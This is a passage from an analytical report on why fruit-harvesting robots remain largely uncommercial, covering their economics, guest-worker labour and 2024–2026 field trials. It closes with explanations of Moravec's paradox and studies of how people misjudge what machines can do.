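Charlton and colleagues' break-even price for a nine-arm apple robot works out to about $8,800 an arm, whereas Delbridge assumed about $31,000 an arm for a strawberry harvester. The machines are different, and neither figure is a market price. But at Delbridge's price per arm, the apple robot would cost about $280,000, well above its break-even price even at the 2024 wage.

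### Short seasons, repairs and small farms

Charlton and colleagues assume the robot works 90 days a year at ten hours a day, so it is idle for about nine-tenths of the hours in a year. If one machine could harvest 81 acres instead of 40.5, a grower could pay about $181,000 for it. Moving it to other regions as their fruit ripens would spread the cost, but the company or grower would have to pay for transport and for staff who can set it up in unfamiliar orchards.

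A strawberry robot has a longer season, but the amount of fruit varies from month to month. Delbridge's machine can cover the whole field only when fruit is sparse, and it needs help from crews in the busiest months. Under his assumptions, it harvests between 10% and 50% of its field's crop.

Repair costs are a large uncertainty. Charlton and colleagues budget $300 an arm each year, or $2,700 for the machine, while Delbridge budgets $50,000. If upkeep on the apple robot were $10,000 a year, its break-even price would fall from $79,000 to about $16,000, and at roughly $12,000 a year it would reach zero. A breakdown at harvest also costs more than the repair, because ripe fruit can spoil before the machine is fixed. Charlton and colleagues expect many growers to put off buying unreliable machines until better models come out.

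A harvesting robot usually does one job on one crop. The tractor, by contrast, spread on small farms because one machine could do many jobs with different attachments, according to an article in the agricultural economics magazine Choices. The article gives a price of more than $50,000 for a strawberry robot. Even if it picked as fast as people, it would need 3.5 to 4.8 acres to save that much in wages in one year.

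About 90% of the 9,000 American strawberry farms in the 2017 farm census had eight acres or less. That leaves roughly 900 larger farms as the main customers. A company that spent $50 million on development, as Tortuga did, would have to recover more than $55,000 from each of them, on top of the cost of building the robots. This is possible because large farms would buy several machines each, but a market this small can support few competitors.

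Salisbury told growers that picking a canopy 20 inches deep cost Abundant twice as much as picking one 10 inches deep. A grower who had older trees with deeper canopies would have to replant before a robot was worth using.

### Guest workers as the alternative

A robot also competes with the foreign workers whom American farms can hire for a season through the H-2A programme. In 2023 the government certified 378,000 H-2A jobs, 35,680 of them in Washington. Employers must pay at least a set hourly rate, which in 2024 ranged from $14.50 to $19.75 in the main strawberry regions, and must also provide housing and transport. Orchard operators in Washington told Charlton and colleagues that these fixed costs added about $4.50 an hour.

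This labour is expensive for farm work but cheap compared with a robot that leaves 40% of the crop unpicked. The same workers can pick cherries in June and apples in September, and the grower doesn't have to buy a harvester. However, growers must apply for workers before they know exactly when the fruit will ripen, and some workers have arrived late after being held up at the border for weeks.

Today's growers can also hire guest workers, unlike the tomato growers who lost the bracero programme in 1964. H-2A visas have no annual limit, so growers face rising costs but few are left without workers. They have reason to be interested in robots, but not to buy one that works poorly.

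In October 2025 the Department of Labor issued an interim rule that lowered the required hourly rate for most guest workers, partly through an allowance for employer-provided housing, which made robots less competitive. State minimum wages limit the effect in places such as Washington and California. In Charlton and colleagues' baseline, a 10% fall in wages would halve the robot's break-even price, and a fall of about 20% would reduce it to zero. A company that based its prices on 2024 wages could lose its market because of a regulatory change alone.

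### Was too little spent?

A simpler explanation for the slow progress is that few people worked on the problem and they had little money. The history partly supports this. Peterson (1992) wrote in *Harvest Mechanization for Deciduous Tree Fruits and Brambles* that public support for research on harvesting tree fruit by machine peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. Bob Bergland, President Carter's agriculture secretary, refused to fund "any project that results in savings on farm labor", though he later allowed exceptions when a project eased drudgery or workers were scarce.

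Over the following ten years the Department of Agriculture's research service cut its work on mechanical harvesting of deciduous tree fruits by 75%. It also ended its citrus harvesting project and its one vegetable project, each of which had the equivalent of only about two full-time scientists. Peterson, a harvesting engineer at the department who wanted the funding restored, warned that much of the expertise had gone and would take years to rebuild. The cuts came in the decade when cameras and computers were becoming good enough to guide a robot.

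Effort stayed modest afterwards. The robots counted in the 2014 and 2022 reviews average only about two a year worldwide, and the money that Florida's citrus industry spent from 1995 went mostly on shakers. Abundant, Advanced Farm and Tortuga together raised about $105 million over roughly nine years, while Oishii alone has raised $370 million to grow strawberries indoors.

Money clearly mattered for bulk harvesting. Peterson credits publicly funded research with helping to raise the mechanised share of the tart cherry and prune harvests from under 10% to over 80% within six to eight years of the end of the bracero programme. But the same engineers also worked on apples and peaches for the fresh market during the same well-funded period. In 1992 bruising was still a major obstacle to most of those machines, and uneven ripening held back the peach harvesters. Despite similar funding, only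 the crops that could stand rough handling were mechanised, so the difficulty of the task must account for part of the delay.

The start-ups' shortage of money is harder to interpret, because investors decide how much to put in by estimating their return. A break-even price of $79,000, on assumptions that no published robot had met, is a good reason to hold back. Low spending was therefore partly a result of the difficulty of the task and cannot be treated as a separate cause. The founders' estimates, however, suggest that more money might have been enough. Salisbury thought that $5 million from growers would have brought in the rest from venture capitalists, and Cobb put the remaining cost of a viable apple harvester at $5 million to $10 million. Those are small sums for an industry that employs tens of thousands of pickers. But each grower would have paid for a machine that all the others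 could buy too, and the state's research commission gave Abundant only about $650,000 over two years.

Harvest CROO comes closest to a test of what steady support can do. The growers who would use its machine backed it from 2012 without demanding the quick returns that venture capitalists expect. It still took seven years to go from picking about half of the ripe berries to announcing that it had matched human crews, although Pitzer had expected commercial work within two. More money might have shortened that, but patient and well-informed backing did not make the problem easy. The lack of such backing elsewhere probably explains some of the delay, but not why people still pick most of the fruit.

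## What harvesting robots can do in 2025 and 2026

While several well-funded start-ups were closing, a small research group at Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture kept improving one apple-picking robot. Its papers, which include field results from two consecutive harvests, report the robot's failures as well as its successes. The group's earlier single-armed machines succeeded 52.1% of the time in a 2022 paper and 65.2% to 82.4% of the time in a 2024 paper, depending on the orchard. The group then added a second arm.

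### The two-armed apple robot

In the 2024 season the two-armed robot tried to pick 607 apples in two Michigan orchards and picked 487, about 80%, averaging 5.97 seconds per attempt. A redesigned machine, tested in Washington State in October 2025, improved more than its figures suggest. It succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues timed each of its arms at 7.53 seconds.

The 5.97 seconds are for the whole machine. One arm of the older robot working alone took 8.29 seconds, so each arm has become about 9% faster. Accuracy improved more. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* reports that 64 of the 487 apples came off on a second or later try. The older robot must therefore have made at least 671 attempts, so at most 73% of them succeeded, compared with 80% for the newer robot. The orchards and apple varieties also changed, so the redesign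 may not account for the whole gain.

The team had run the older arms at 60% of their maximum speed to protect the trees. It ran the newer ones at 95%, which saved only a little time. The two settings are not strictly comparable, because some of the motors had changed and the new layout gives each arm a longer trip to the drop-off point. But parts of the cycle do not get shorter when the arm moves faster, such as the one second it spends moving slowly towards the apple while the suction builds up. Harrell's orange picker took 3 to 7 seconds per fruit in the 1980s, although the apple cycle includes carrying the fruit to a padded ramp.

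These times convert to apples an hour as follows:

| Picker | Apples an hour |
|---|---|
| 2024 robot, both arms | at most 440 |
| 2025 robot, both arms | 530 to 765 |
| Hand picker with a ladder | about 1,400 |
| Worker on a moving platform | about 2,600 |

Zhu and colleagues don't report how long the two newer arms take when working together in an orchard, so the range for the 2025 robot is an estimate. If neither arm ever had to wait, the machine would make 956 attempts an hour and pick about 765 apples. In 2024, however, the second arm cut the time per attempt by only 28%, while two fully independent arms would have cut it by half. The same 28% saving on the newer machine gives about 530 apples an hour. The hand picker's figure is based on the 1.5 hours per bin that Charlton and colleagues assume, with 200-gram apples. The platform worker's figure comes from the Pennsylvania trial.

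The robot's figures exclude the time it takes to move between trees. An operator drives the tractor, stops at each tree and adjusts the platform. For now, that person would harvest more apples by hand than the robot does.

Renfu Lu, who leads the project at the Department of Agriculture, expects this to change. In *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*, an article on the trade site FreshFruitPortal, he says the robot averages four to five seconds per apple and should get down to two or three. His team is also developing a self-driving platform with four two-armed modules. At the 2025 robot's speed, four modules would pick roughly 2,100 to 3,100 apples an hour, about as many as one fast worker on a platform or two workers using ladders.

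Lu's goal is for robots to pick 80% of the fruit and people to pick the rest. The best robots of the 1980s and 1990s harvested about the same share, 75% to 80% of the crop. The 80.0% from the Washington trials is a more generous measure than either, because it excludes apples the robot never tried to pick.

The Washington score also excludes stops where the team was still calibrating or tuning the robot. The team tested about 250 trees but counted 195 stops. Excluding those stops is a fair way to judge a design, but a grower's robot would need calibrating too.

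Hidden fruit is still the main cause of failure. The group reviewed 130 videos from the 2024 season and counted the causes of failed picks, sometimes several for one apple. Leaves and branches hiding the fruit came up 207 times, tightly packed clusters 159 times, overexposed pictures 101 times and suction problems 80 times. The 2025 robot no longer failed because of overexposure, but heavy foliage still made it miss apples or misjudge where they were.

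Fruit quality depended on the variety. The team graded 297 apples soon after the robot picked them in Michigan, and 91.2% made the top grade, Extra Fancy. Of the apples that people picked and sent through the same conveyors, 98.0% did. Robot picking did not lower the grade of EverCrisp apples, but only 84.7% of the robot's Pink Ladies made the top grade, against 98.6% of those picked by hand. Only two of the 297 apples graded below Fancy, the next grade down. A grower would lose some money on the Pink Ladies, but far less than if they had been sold for juice.

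### What fruiting walls do to the scores

Growers make a fruiting wall by pruning trees and tying the branches to wires to keep the canopy thin, either upright or leaning in a V. The thin canopy should help a robot find more of the crop and fail less often when it reaches for an apple.

The Washington trials seem to contradict this, but they compared two favourable kinds of tree. The two arms succeeded in 78% to 82% of attempts on an upright fruiting wall, depending on the day and the arm, and in 76% to 83% on tall spindle trees, which are narrow and cone-shaped and stand close together. Like the fruiting wall, tall spindle is a modern, narrow system that the industry considers suitable for machines.

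Harvesting robots succeed less often in older or less tidy orchards. Xia and colleagues point out that the Michigan group's single-armed robot, using the same detection software, succeeded 82.4% of the time in a well-pruned orchard and 65.2% in a dense one, so the difference in trees nearly doubled its failure rate. Lu gives a success rate of 60% to 80% for the two-armed robot in Michigan orchards, where the trees are often less uniform.

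Success per attempt probably understates the canopy's effect because it excludes apples the robot cannot see or reach. Washington State University (2025) notes that canopy structure strongly influences picking efficiency and cycle time. A robot's score on a fruiting wall is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in an orchard planted for ladders 30 years ago.

### Smaller trials with other crops

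The blueberry robot that Xia and colleagues built is at a much earlier stage. It tried to pick from 25 clusters on ten bushes at a research farm in Georgia and grasped 23 of them. This 92% success rate measures whether the gripper closed on the cluster, not whether it picked all the ripe berries. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%.

To measure picking speed, the team lined the gripper up with each cluster by hand. The gripper then picked 32 berries a minute, 90% of them ripe, while the human picker picked 55 a minute, 98% of them ripe. The robot would be slower working alone, because it would also have to find each cluster and move the arm there. Its main camera had only 29 of the 72 surveyed clusters in view. If the robot went only to those and grasped 92% of them, it would grasp about 37% of all the clusters, although a second camera on the wrist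 might detect some of the others.

The robot's berries were also 15% to 21% less firm than hand-picked ones. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the team measured the robot's berries about five hours after harvest and the hand-picked ones immediately. But the robot's parts cost only $3,326, so a grower could afford many arms.

A new pepper robot had trouble with the stalk, as SWEEPER did. Bhat, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting*, describe a machine that holds the pepper with one arm and cuts the stalk with the other. They designed it for open fields but tested it indoors, on real green peppers hung from strings among six artificial plants. It harvested 30 of 47 peppers, or 64%, though they report 61%.

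In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter passed slightly above or below the stalk. The vision software found stalks less reliably than peppers and outlined them much less precisely. The robot succeeded 92.3% of the time in a simulation that supplied each pepper's position with some random error added, so the cameras did not have to find anything. Bhat and colleagues report the same average time, 69.25 seconds, for the simulation and the real tests. An exact match is unlikely, so one of the two is probably a mistake. At that speed, the robot takes more than ten times as long as a person, who needs about six seconds.

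Researchers led by Washington State University built a strawberry robot with a fan that blows air through tubes beside its soft fingers to push leaves aside. According to Technology Networks' *Researchers Design Strawberry-Picking Robot*, it picked 74% of all the ripe fruit with the fan and 58% without it. The strawberries grew in the ground, where leaves cover more of them than in raised "table-top" systems. Delbridge had considered picking 70% to 80% of the berries at 10 seconds each a reasonable goal for a commercial harvester. The robot picked a large enough share with the fan, but it took 20 seconds per berry.

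### Learning to pick from demonstrations

All of these robots use neural networks to find the fruit, but engineers programmed how the arms move. With a learned policy, a neural network also controls the movement. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. This is attractive for harvesting because nobody has to write rules for pushing an arm through leaves.

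*HarvestPoint-ACT*, which appeared in August 2026, shows both the promise and the difficulty of robotic harvesting. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations, each a single attempt to pick an artificial orange that a magnet held to an artificial tree, and trained five policies on them. They then gave each policy 25 attempts.

Four of the policies were general-purpose designs. One had learned from other robot data before training on oranges, and another received pictures with the outline of every fruit marked. Each policy reached the chosen orange in 19 to 21 of its 25 attempts but picked none, because the gripper always closed before its fingers touched the fruit. These policies worked from colour pictures and had no measurement of the distance to the fruit.

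The fifth policy used separate software to detect the oranges and rank them by how hidden and how far away they were. The software then used a depth camera to calculate where the gripper should close on the best one. The policy received that point as a few numbers along with the picture. If a leaf covered the orange during the approach, the software kept the last known position. This policy picked 22 of the 25.

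The gap between none and 22 has more to do with distance than with learning. The camera on the robot's wrist recorded depth, but the general policies received only its colour images. A general policy with the depth images might have picked some of the oranges, but the researchers did not test one. They also trained on very few demonstrations. The successful policy combines conventional software, which chooses the target, with a learned network, which makes the movement.

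The test was also easier than picking in an orchard because each magnet let go at the same force, the fruit could not bruise, and bright oranges stood out against the leaves. Even so, the success rate fell from 90% for the least hidden oranges to 75% for the most hidden, and the average time rose from 11.6 to 28.9 seconds. These times are doubtful because the researchers say they stopped each attempt after 10 seconds.

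Learned policies have worked outdoors too. Bhat and colleagues credit Kim, Silwal and Kantor (2025) with the first robot for harvesting peppers in unprotected fields, which learned from demonstrations. It often missed when cutting, partly because it did not locate the stalk.

### What growers can use in late 2026

Farms already pay for some robots, but mostly for jobs that don't involve handling fruit. Clarridge (2026), in *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers*, reports on systems that steer sprayers through orchards without a driver and drones that scare birds away from blueberries and cherries. For harvesting, the position differs by crop:

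| Crop | Stage in late 2026 | Measured in trials | Claimed by companies or backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Prototype | 80% per attempt, 7.53 seconds per arm | 3 to 4 seconds per arm |
| Strawberries in fields | Trials, with one launch planned for April 2026 | 74% of ripe fruit, 20 seconds per berry | 30 kg an hour |
| Strawberries indoors | In use on Oishii's own farms | | |
| Cherry tomatoes in greenhouses | Trials with two commercial growers | | |
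| Blueberries for the fresh market | Research prototype | 23 of 25 clusters grasped | |
| Sweet peppers | Research prototype | 30 of 47 picked indoors | |

The apple claim concerns AgriDynamics Robotics, whose vacuum picker uses technology from Michigan State University, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Agridynamics Robotics*. The company is probably the start-up that Lu says the university has formed to sell the robot. Danny Bernstein, who runs Reservoir Farms, told Clarridge in October 2026 that each arm could pick an apple in three to four seconds, nearly as fast as a skilled picker. Reservoir Farms plans to open a test site in Washington's Yakima Valley in spring 2027, and AgriDynamics will refine its prototype there.

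If every attempt succeeded, an arm that fast would pick 900 to 1,200 apples an hour, close to the rate of the hand picker with a ladder in the table above but less than half that of the workers on a platform. It is also about twice as fast as the arms that Zhu and colleagues timed a year earlier. The claim may be true, but it is easier to make a few quick picks in testing than to average that speed over a working day.

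Ines Hanrahan, who directs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, told Clarridge that growers would not invest in robots that nobody had tested locally. Her commission is still paying for new designs. *2026 WA Tree Fruit Research Commission Grant Awards for Technology* (Beuhler and Hanrahan, 2026) lists a one-year, $61,000 grant, enough for a prototype at most, for an apple harvester with two industrial arms that puts fruit into the bin without a conveyor.

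The strawberry claim comes from DailyRobotics, an Israeli start-up that told AgFunderNews in late 2025 that its two-armed harvester picked about 30 kilograms an hour in the field, two to three times as fast as a person. If the comparison refers to that speed, a person would pick only 10 to 15 kilograms an hour. A standard tray holds about eight pounds (3.6 kilograms), so at Delbridge's piece rate of $1.90 a tray, that person would earn between $5 and $8 an hour. That is far below California's minimum wage, so the company probably compared its robot with slow pickers or with a crew picking a thin crop.

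Harvesting robots have come closest to routine work in indoor farms. Oishii, for example, uses them on its own strawberry farms, but because it owns both the robots and the crop, this does not show that other growers would pay for them. In Japan, the robot developer Tokuiten began trials of a suction-based cherry tomato harvester at two commercial greenhouses in December 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Japanese tomato grower takes harvesting robots into commercial greenhouse trials* (2026).

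### Harvesting compared with other robot tasks

Most tasks that involve handling varied objects are still at a similar stage to fruit picking. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 robot tasks for the research group Epoch AI and sorted them into five stages, from early research to production. Harvesting was not one of the tasks, but by their definitions the apple robot would probably count as validated in the lab or close to a pilot, alongside robots that fold laundry and sort parcels. The pepper robot would rank lower, near robots that plug in cables.

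Picking up varied items in a warehouse was the only assessed handling task that had reached production. Robots there succeed more than 99% of the time, while the apple robot fails on one attempt in five, at least 20 times as often. A warehouse can be arranged around the robot, and its goods are not hidden behind leaves. Amazon's Vulcan robot also calls a person when it cannot handle an item. An apple robot could do the same, but at its current failure rate it would need help very often.

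Robots do worse at household tasks. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that they failed about 88% of them (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). This does not mean that picking apples is easier than housework, because the apple robot does one job that its engineers designed it for, whereas a household robot has to do many different ones.

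Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than reliability, because a robot can make up for slow work by running 20 hours a day. At 530 to 765 apples an hour, the two-armed apple robot would pick 10,600 to 15,300 apples in 20 hours, as many as a hand picker with a ladder would pick in 8 to 11 hours. But the apple robot needs an operator, who would have to work the night shift too, so long hours will help only once the platform drives itself.

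### The shortage of training data

Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, a robot's ability to take a task it learned in one place and do it elsewhere with new objects. Many companies are trying to improve transfer by training on more data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so someone has to produce the data, usually by steering a robot through a task repeatedly.

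There is evidence that training on more and broader data helps. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from around 104 homes, and its robot could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The Toyota Research Institute found that a model first trained on broad data did at least as well on nearly all tasks as models trained for one task each. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks admits he had greatly underestimated this approach. He had thought a robot would need a sense of force to turn a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and more demonstrations.

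More data does not always make robots reliable, however. Physical Intelligence's success rate on those challenge tasks averaged about 52%. A Google DeepMind robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations laced a shoe successfully 70% of the time. With a messier starting position and 3,000 demonstrations, the success rate was 40%.

Data for harvesting is especially hard to collect because the season may last only a few weeks and trees differ from one orchard to the next. Robots in paid use could record data every day, but growers won't pay for robots until they work well. Warehouses probably avoided this problem because simpler machines were already useful enough there to justify their cost.

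Even so, a shortage of movement data explains only part of the apple robot's failures. The software that finds its apples builds on models trained on huge collections of ordinary photographs, but it still fails or loses accuracy when foliage hides most of an apple. With more demonstrations, a policy could learn to push leaves aside, twist a stem that doesn't detach easily, or move the camera to look behind a branch, but the arm could not reach any farther.

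Better language models have not made up for the missing robot data either, although they are starting to help. The AI company Anthropic tested whether language models could control robots and found that they did far better working through a policy trained on robot data than controlling the arm directly. The policy did worse with a language model supervising it than it did alone, and much worse with older models. The best recent models have closed most of that gap, and the strongest ones help with tasks that the policy cannot do by itself.

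## Explanations of why easy-looking tasks are hard for machines, 1988 to 2026

The shortage of robot data is a recent explanation for an old observation. By the 1980s computers could play a decent game of checkers, but no robot could see and move about as well as a toddler. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation famous in 1988 and tried to explain it, and other researchers have since offered other explanations. A full explanation has to cover both why it is hard to build a machine that picks fruit and why people expect it to be easy, but most of the proposed explanations cover only one.

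### Old skills that people do not notice using

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. He argued that the large parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement hold about a billion years of experience of how the world works, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people have not yet mastered it. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

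On this view, people are extremely good at seeing and grasping but rather bad at mathematics, so a machine has to meet a much higher standard to pick fruit as well as a person than to calculate as well as one.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as quickly as a human retina does, which was roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer at the time. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, says that a person doing a long calculation by hand handles about one digit a second, but that the same brain, rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits that each did 100 calculations a second, would do a trillion calculations a second.

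Machines largely learned to see once computers were fast enough, as we would expect if computing power were the only obstacle. But picking improved much less than detection, so a lack of computing power explains the poor vision of 1980s robots better than it explains what robots still cannot do.

Moravec's account also doesn't explain why people misjudge the task, since a skill could be very old and still feel difficult. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered an explanation: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." People notice simple mental processes that work badly, such as long division, and overlook complicated ones that work smoothly.

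In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang describes filming himself opening a resealable packet of dates. He counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds, such as judging how much force the packaging could withstand and adjusting his grip when it slipped. He had not noticed them until he went through the video frame by frame. Teams at Google had needed two to three years to develop a general method for one of these skills, grasping any object. At that rate, a single team working through the other 13 in turn would need 26 to 39 years. This is only an illustration, because a robot might learn several skills together. The count is also approximate, because Jang found it hard to say where one grasp ended and the next began.

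Skills that people cannot observe in themselves are also hard to write down as rules. The economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. The early history of fruit detection fits the paradox well, because engineers could not state what makes an orange look like an orange at every hour of the day. The problem eased once neural networks could learn from labelled pictures instead of rules.

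SFTW's *Moravec's Paradox for Ag Robotics*, a newsletter article about farm technology, applies the evolutionary account to strawberry picking. It asks whether engineers can compress 16,000 to 160,000 generations of human evolution into a few years. This comparison assumes that a machine has to acquire the skill the way people's ancestors did. But the tomato harvester worked without most of that skill, and Williams and colleagues' network learned to detect kiwifruit from 63 labelled pictures.

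### Do easy tasks show little variation between people?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation was incomplete because some very old abilities are not hard for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He offers a fuller account, which he describes as speculative, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024).

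He argues that genes carry too little information to store skills in the brain directly. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the body and the brain's layout and methods of learning, and each person has to learn the rest.

Leading AI systems already train on far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime, and their training uses at least as much computation as the brain does in that time. Erdil argues that where people still do better, the brain must be using better algorithms. He expects to find those only in skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, because natural selection works slowly and favors only traits that help with these. Seeing and handling objects meet both conditions, while mathematical research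 meets neither.

Erdil then explains why people get the ranking wrong. When evolution has worked on an ability for a long time, people end up nearly equal at it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than ordinary people or than the person judging, so a task that everyone does about equally well looks easy. This leads to a testable prediction that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task.

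For fruit picking, Erdil's rule implies that workers with similar experience differ little in speed, but the evidence is thin and no one has properly tested it. The two workers in the Pennsylvania platform trial picked at nearly identical speeds, which is consistent with the rule, but the sample is too small to generalize from, and working on the same moving platform may have evened out their speeds. Pitzer's estimate that a strawberry crew picks 60% to 90% of the ripe berries suggests more variation, but it concerns how completely crews pick, and the fields may have differed too. In Washington's cherry trials, workers picked twice as fast from one kind of tree as from another, so a comparison across orchards would confuse differences between pickers with differences between trees. A proper test would time a large crew of equally experienced people on the same trees and compare the spread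 in their speeds with that of another occupation.

Better data might not resolve this, because how much people differ depends on what is measured. Nearly every adult can detach an apple, so people hardly differ in success per attempt, but they may differ a lot in apples picked per hour. If the fastest pickers were several times as fast as the median, picking would be among the jobs that, under the rule, machines should take over early.

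Commenters on Erdil's article ran into the same difficulty. One objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however much they trained. Another replied that those skills, unlike running, are not ancient, and that the fastest marathon took about 2 hours while an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about 9. That makes the best runner about 4.5 times as fast, and it isn't obvious that this is a small difference.

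In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) turned Erdil's idea into scores for the whole American economy. He had three AI models rate more than 19,000 job tasks from a US government database on how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how much unspoken knowledge the task takes, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

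The result agrees with what has happened to fruit picking, but it is weak support for the theory. The models estimated the variation between people, and nobody measured it. Their training data presumably included a good deal about Moravec's paradox, so their ratings may repeat the theory that Schaal wanted to test. He acknowledges that his instructions to the models, which included examples, may have influenced some scores.

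### Judging a machine by one success

People also misjudge machines after watching one succeed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has long argued that they mistake performance for competence, as in his essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). When they hear that a robot has done a task, they assume it can also do the related things a person with that skill could do. In an interview that OODA Loop summarised, Brooks said that people overestimate AI "because they use a model of a person's performance on a task."

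A person who can pick peppers in one greenhouse can usually pick them in the next. The CROPS robot picked 79% of the peppers in its indoor test, which did not include cutting the stalk, but at most 6% in a commercial crop. Anyone who saw only the first test and assumed the robot would adapt like a person would have overestimated its success in the commercial crop by a factor of more than ten. Brooks adds that unless people tightly restrict where an AI system works, they face a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

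Mitchell's 2021 essay describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and one of them is close to Brooks's point. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, the belief that any success lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A milder version of the fallacy applies to harvesting. The robot that picked an apple in France in 1985 was a step towards a commercial machine, but a much smaller step than it looked, because the remaining work was to pick the fruit it could not see or reach.

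Another fallacy, which Mitchell calls "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard", is the misjudgment that Moravec and Minsky described. She finds it in the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's remark that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time needed to recognise one's mother. She also finds it in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 suggestion that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

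Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated unconscious perception, but the harvesting record is more favorable to him. A person spots an apple among leaves in well under a second, and by 2016 a neural network could do that too. Ng's rule covers mental tasks, not reaching past a branch, so it would have misled a reader who applied it to the whole job of picking. Mitchell herself counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but chatbots now do it fluently.

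She also warns against describing programs with words such as "understand", which suggest human abilities that the programs may lack, and against treating intelligence as something that happens only in the brain. The second warning matters for harvesting because much of a picker's skill depends on the hand. Most of the grippers in the 2022 review of harvesting robots had no sensors, so the robots using them could not have worked out what they were holding, however much computation they did.

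### How well people predict what a machine can do

Several research groups have measured these judgments. None of their experiments involved a robot, but together they show which habits people rely on when making them.

People seem to judge the difficulty of physical tasks by what the tasks would demand of their own bodies. *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019) compared people's estimates of how hard block structures would be to build, and how long building would take, with two computed quantities. These were the least work needed to move the blocks into place and the risk that the structure would be unstable, a proxy for the care and precision the builder needs. Together they matched people's estimates better than either did alone. Picking one apple scores low on both measures, because the fruit is light and nothing falls over. Neither measure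 includes the work of finding the object, which is the first difficulty for a picking robot.

People judge their own abilities fairly accurately, but this judgment doesn't carry over well to machines. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), predictions of how long people would take on tasks unaided were off by less than three seconds on average. With AI assistance, the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted. This error appeared in all four kinds of task and at both difficulty levels.

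The most direct test is in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), which used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each was for people by the share who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its chance of success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people.

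Next, 911 participants tried to solve ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with small payments for accuracy. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual accuracy, but participants were wrong about which problems it would get right. They gave it about a 90% chance on the problems that people found easiest and about 65% on the hardest, although its accuracy did not vary with human difficulty. For every ten-percentage-point increase in human difficulty, the estimate for ChatGPT fell by about three points, roughly half as much as the estimate for a person.

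So participants expected too much of the machine on tasks that people find easy and too little on tasks that people find hard. People who expected picking robots soon and AI mathematics late made the same two errors on a larger scale. Participants also raised their estimate of ChatGPT more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered their estimate more when it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one.

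A follow-up experiment tested whether practice corrects this. The problems came in two colours. People solved 78% of one colour and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to keep the first colour and give the AI the second. Each participant made 60 choices and saw the result of each. Afterwards, 34% of those who had worked with a humanlike AI, which had a name and typed out its answers, still gave it both colours, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a plain "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 participants, so the difference is about 11 people, but it supports the idea that a humanlike appearance encourages the error.

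Dreyfuss and Raux also found the habit outside the laboratory, among about 900 current or expecting parents who looked at wrong answers from a parenting chatbot. Some wrong answers were the kind a person might give, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others were strange, such as advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Parents rated both kinds as equally useless. Of those who saw the strange ones, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

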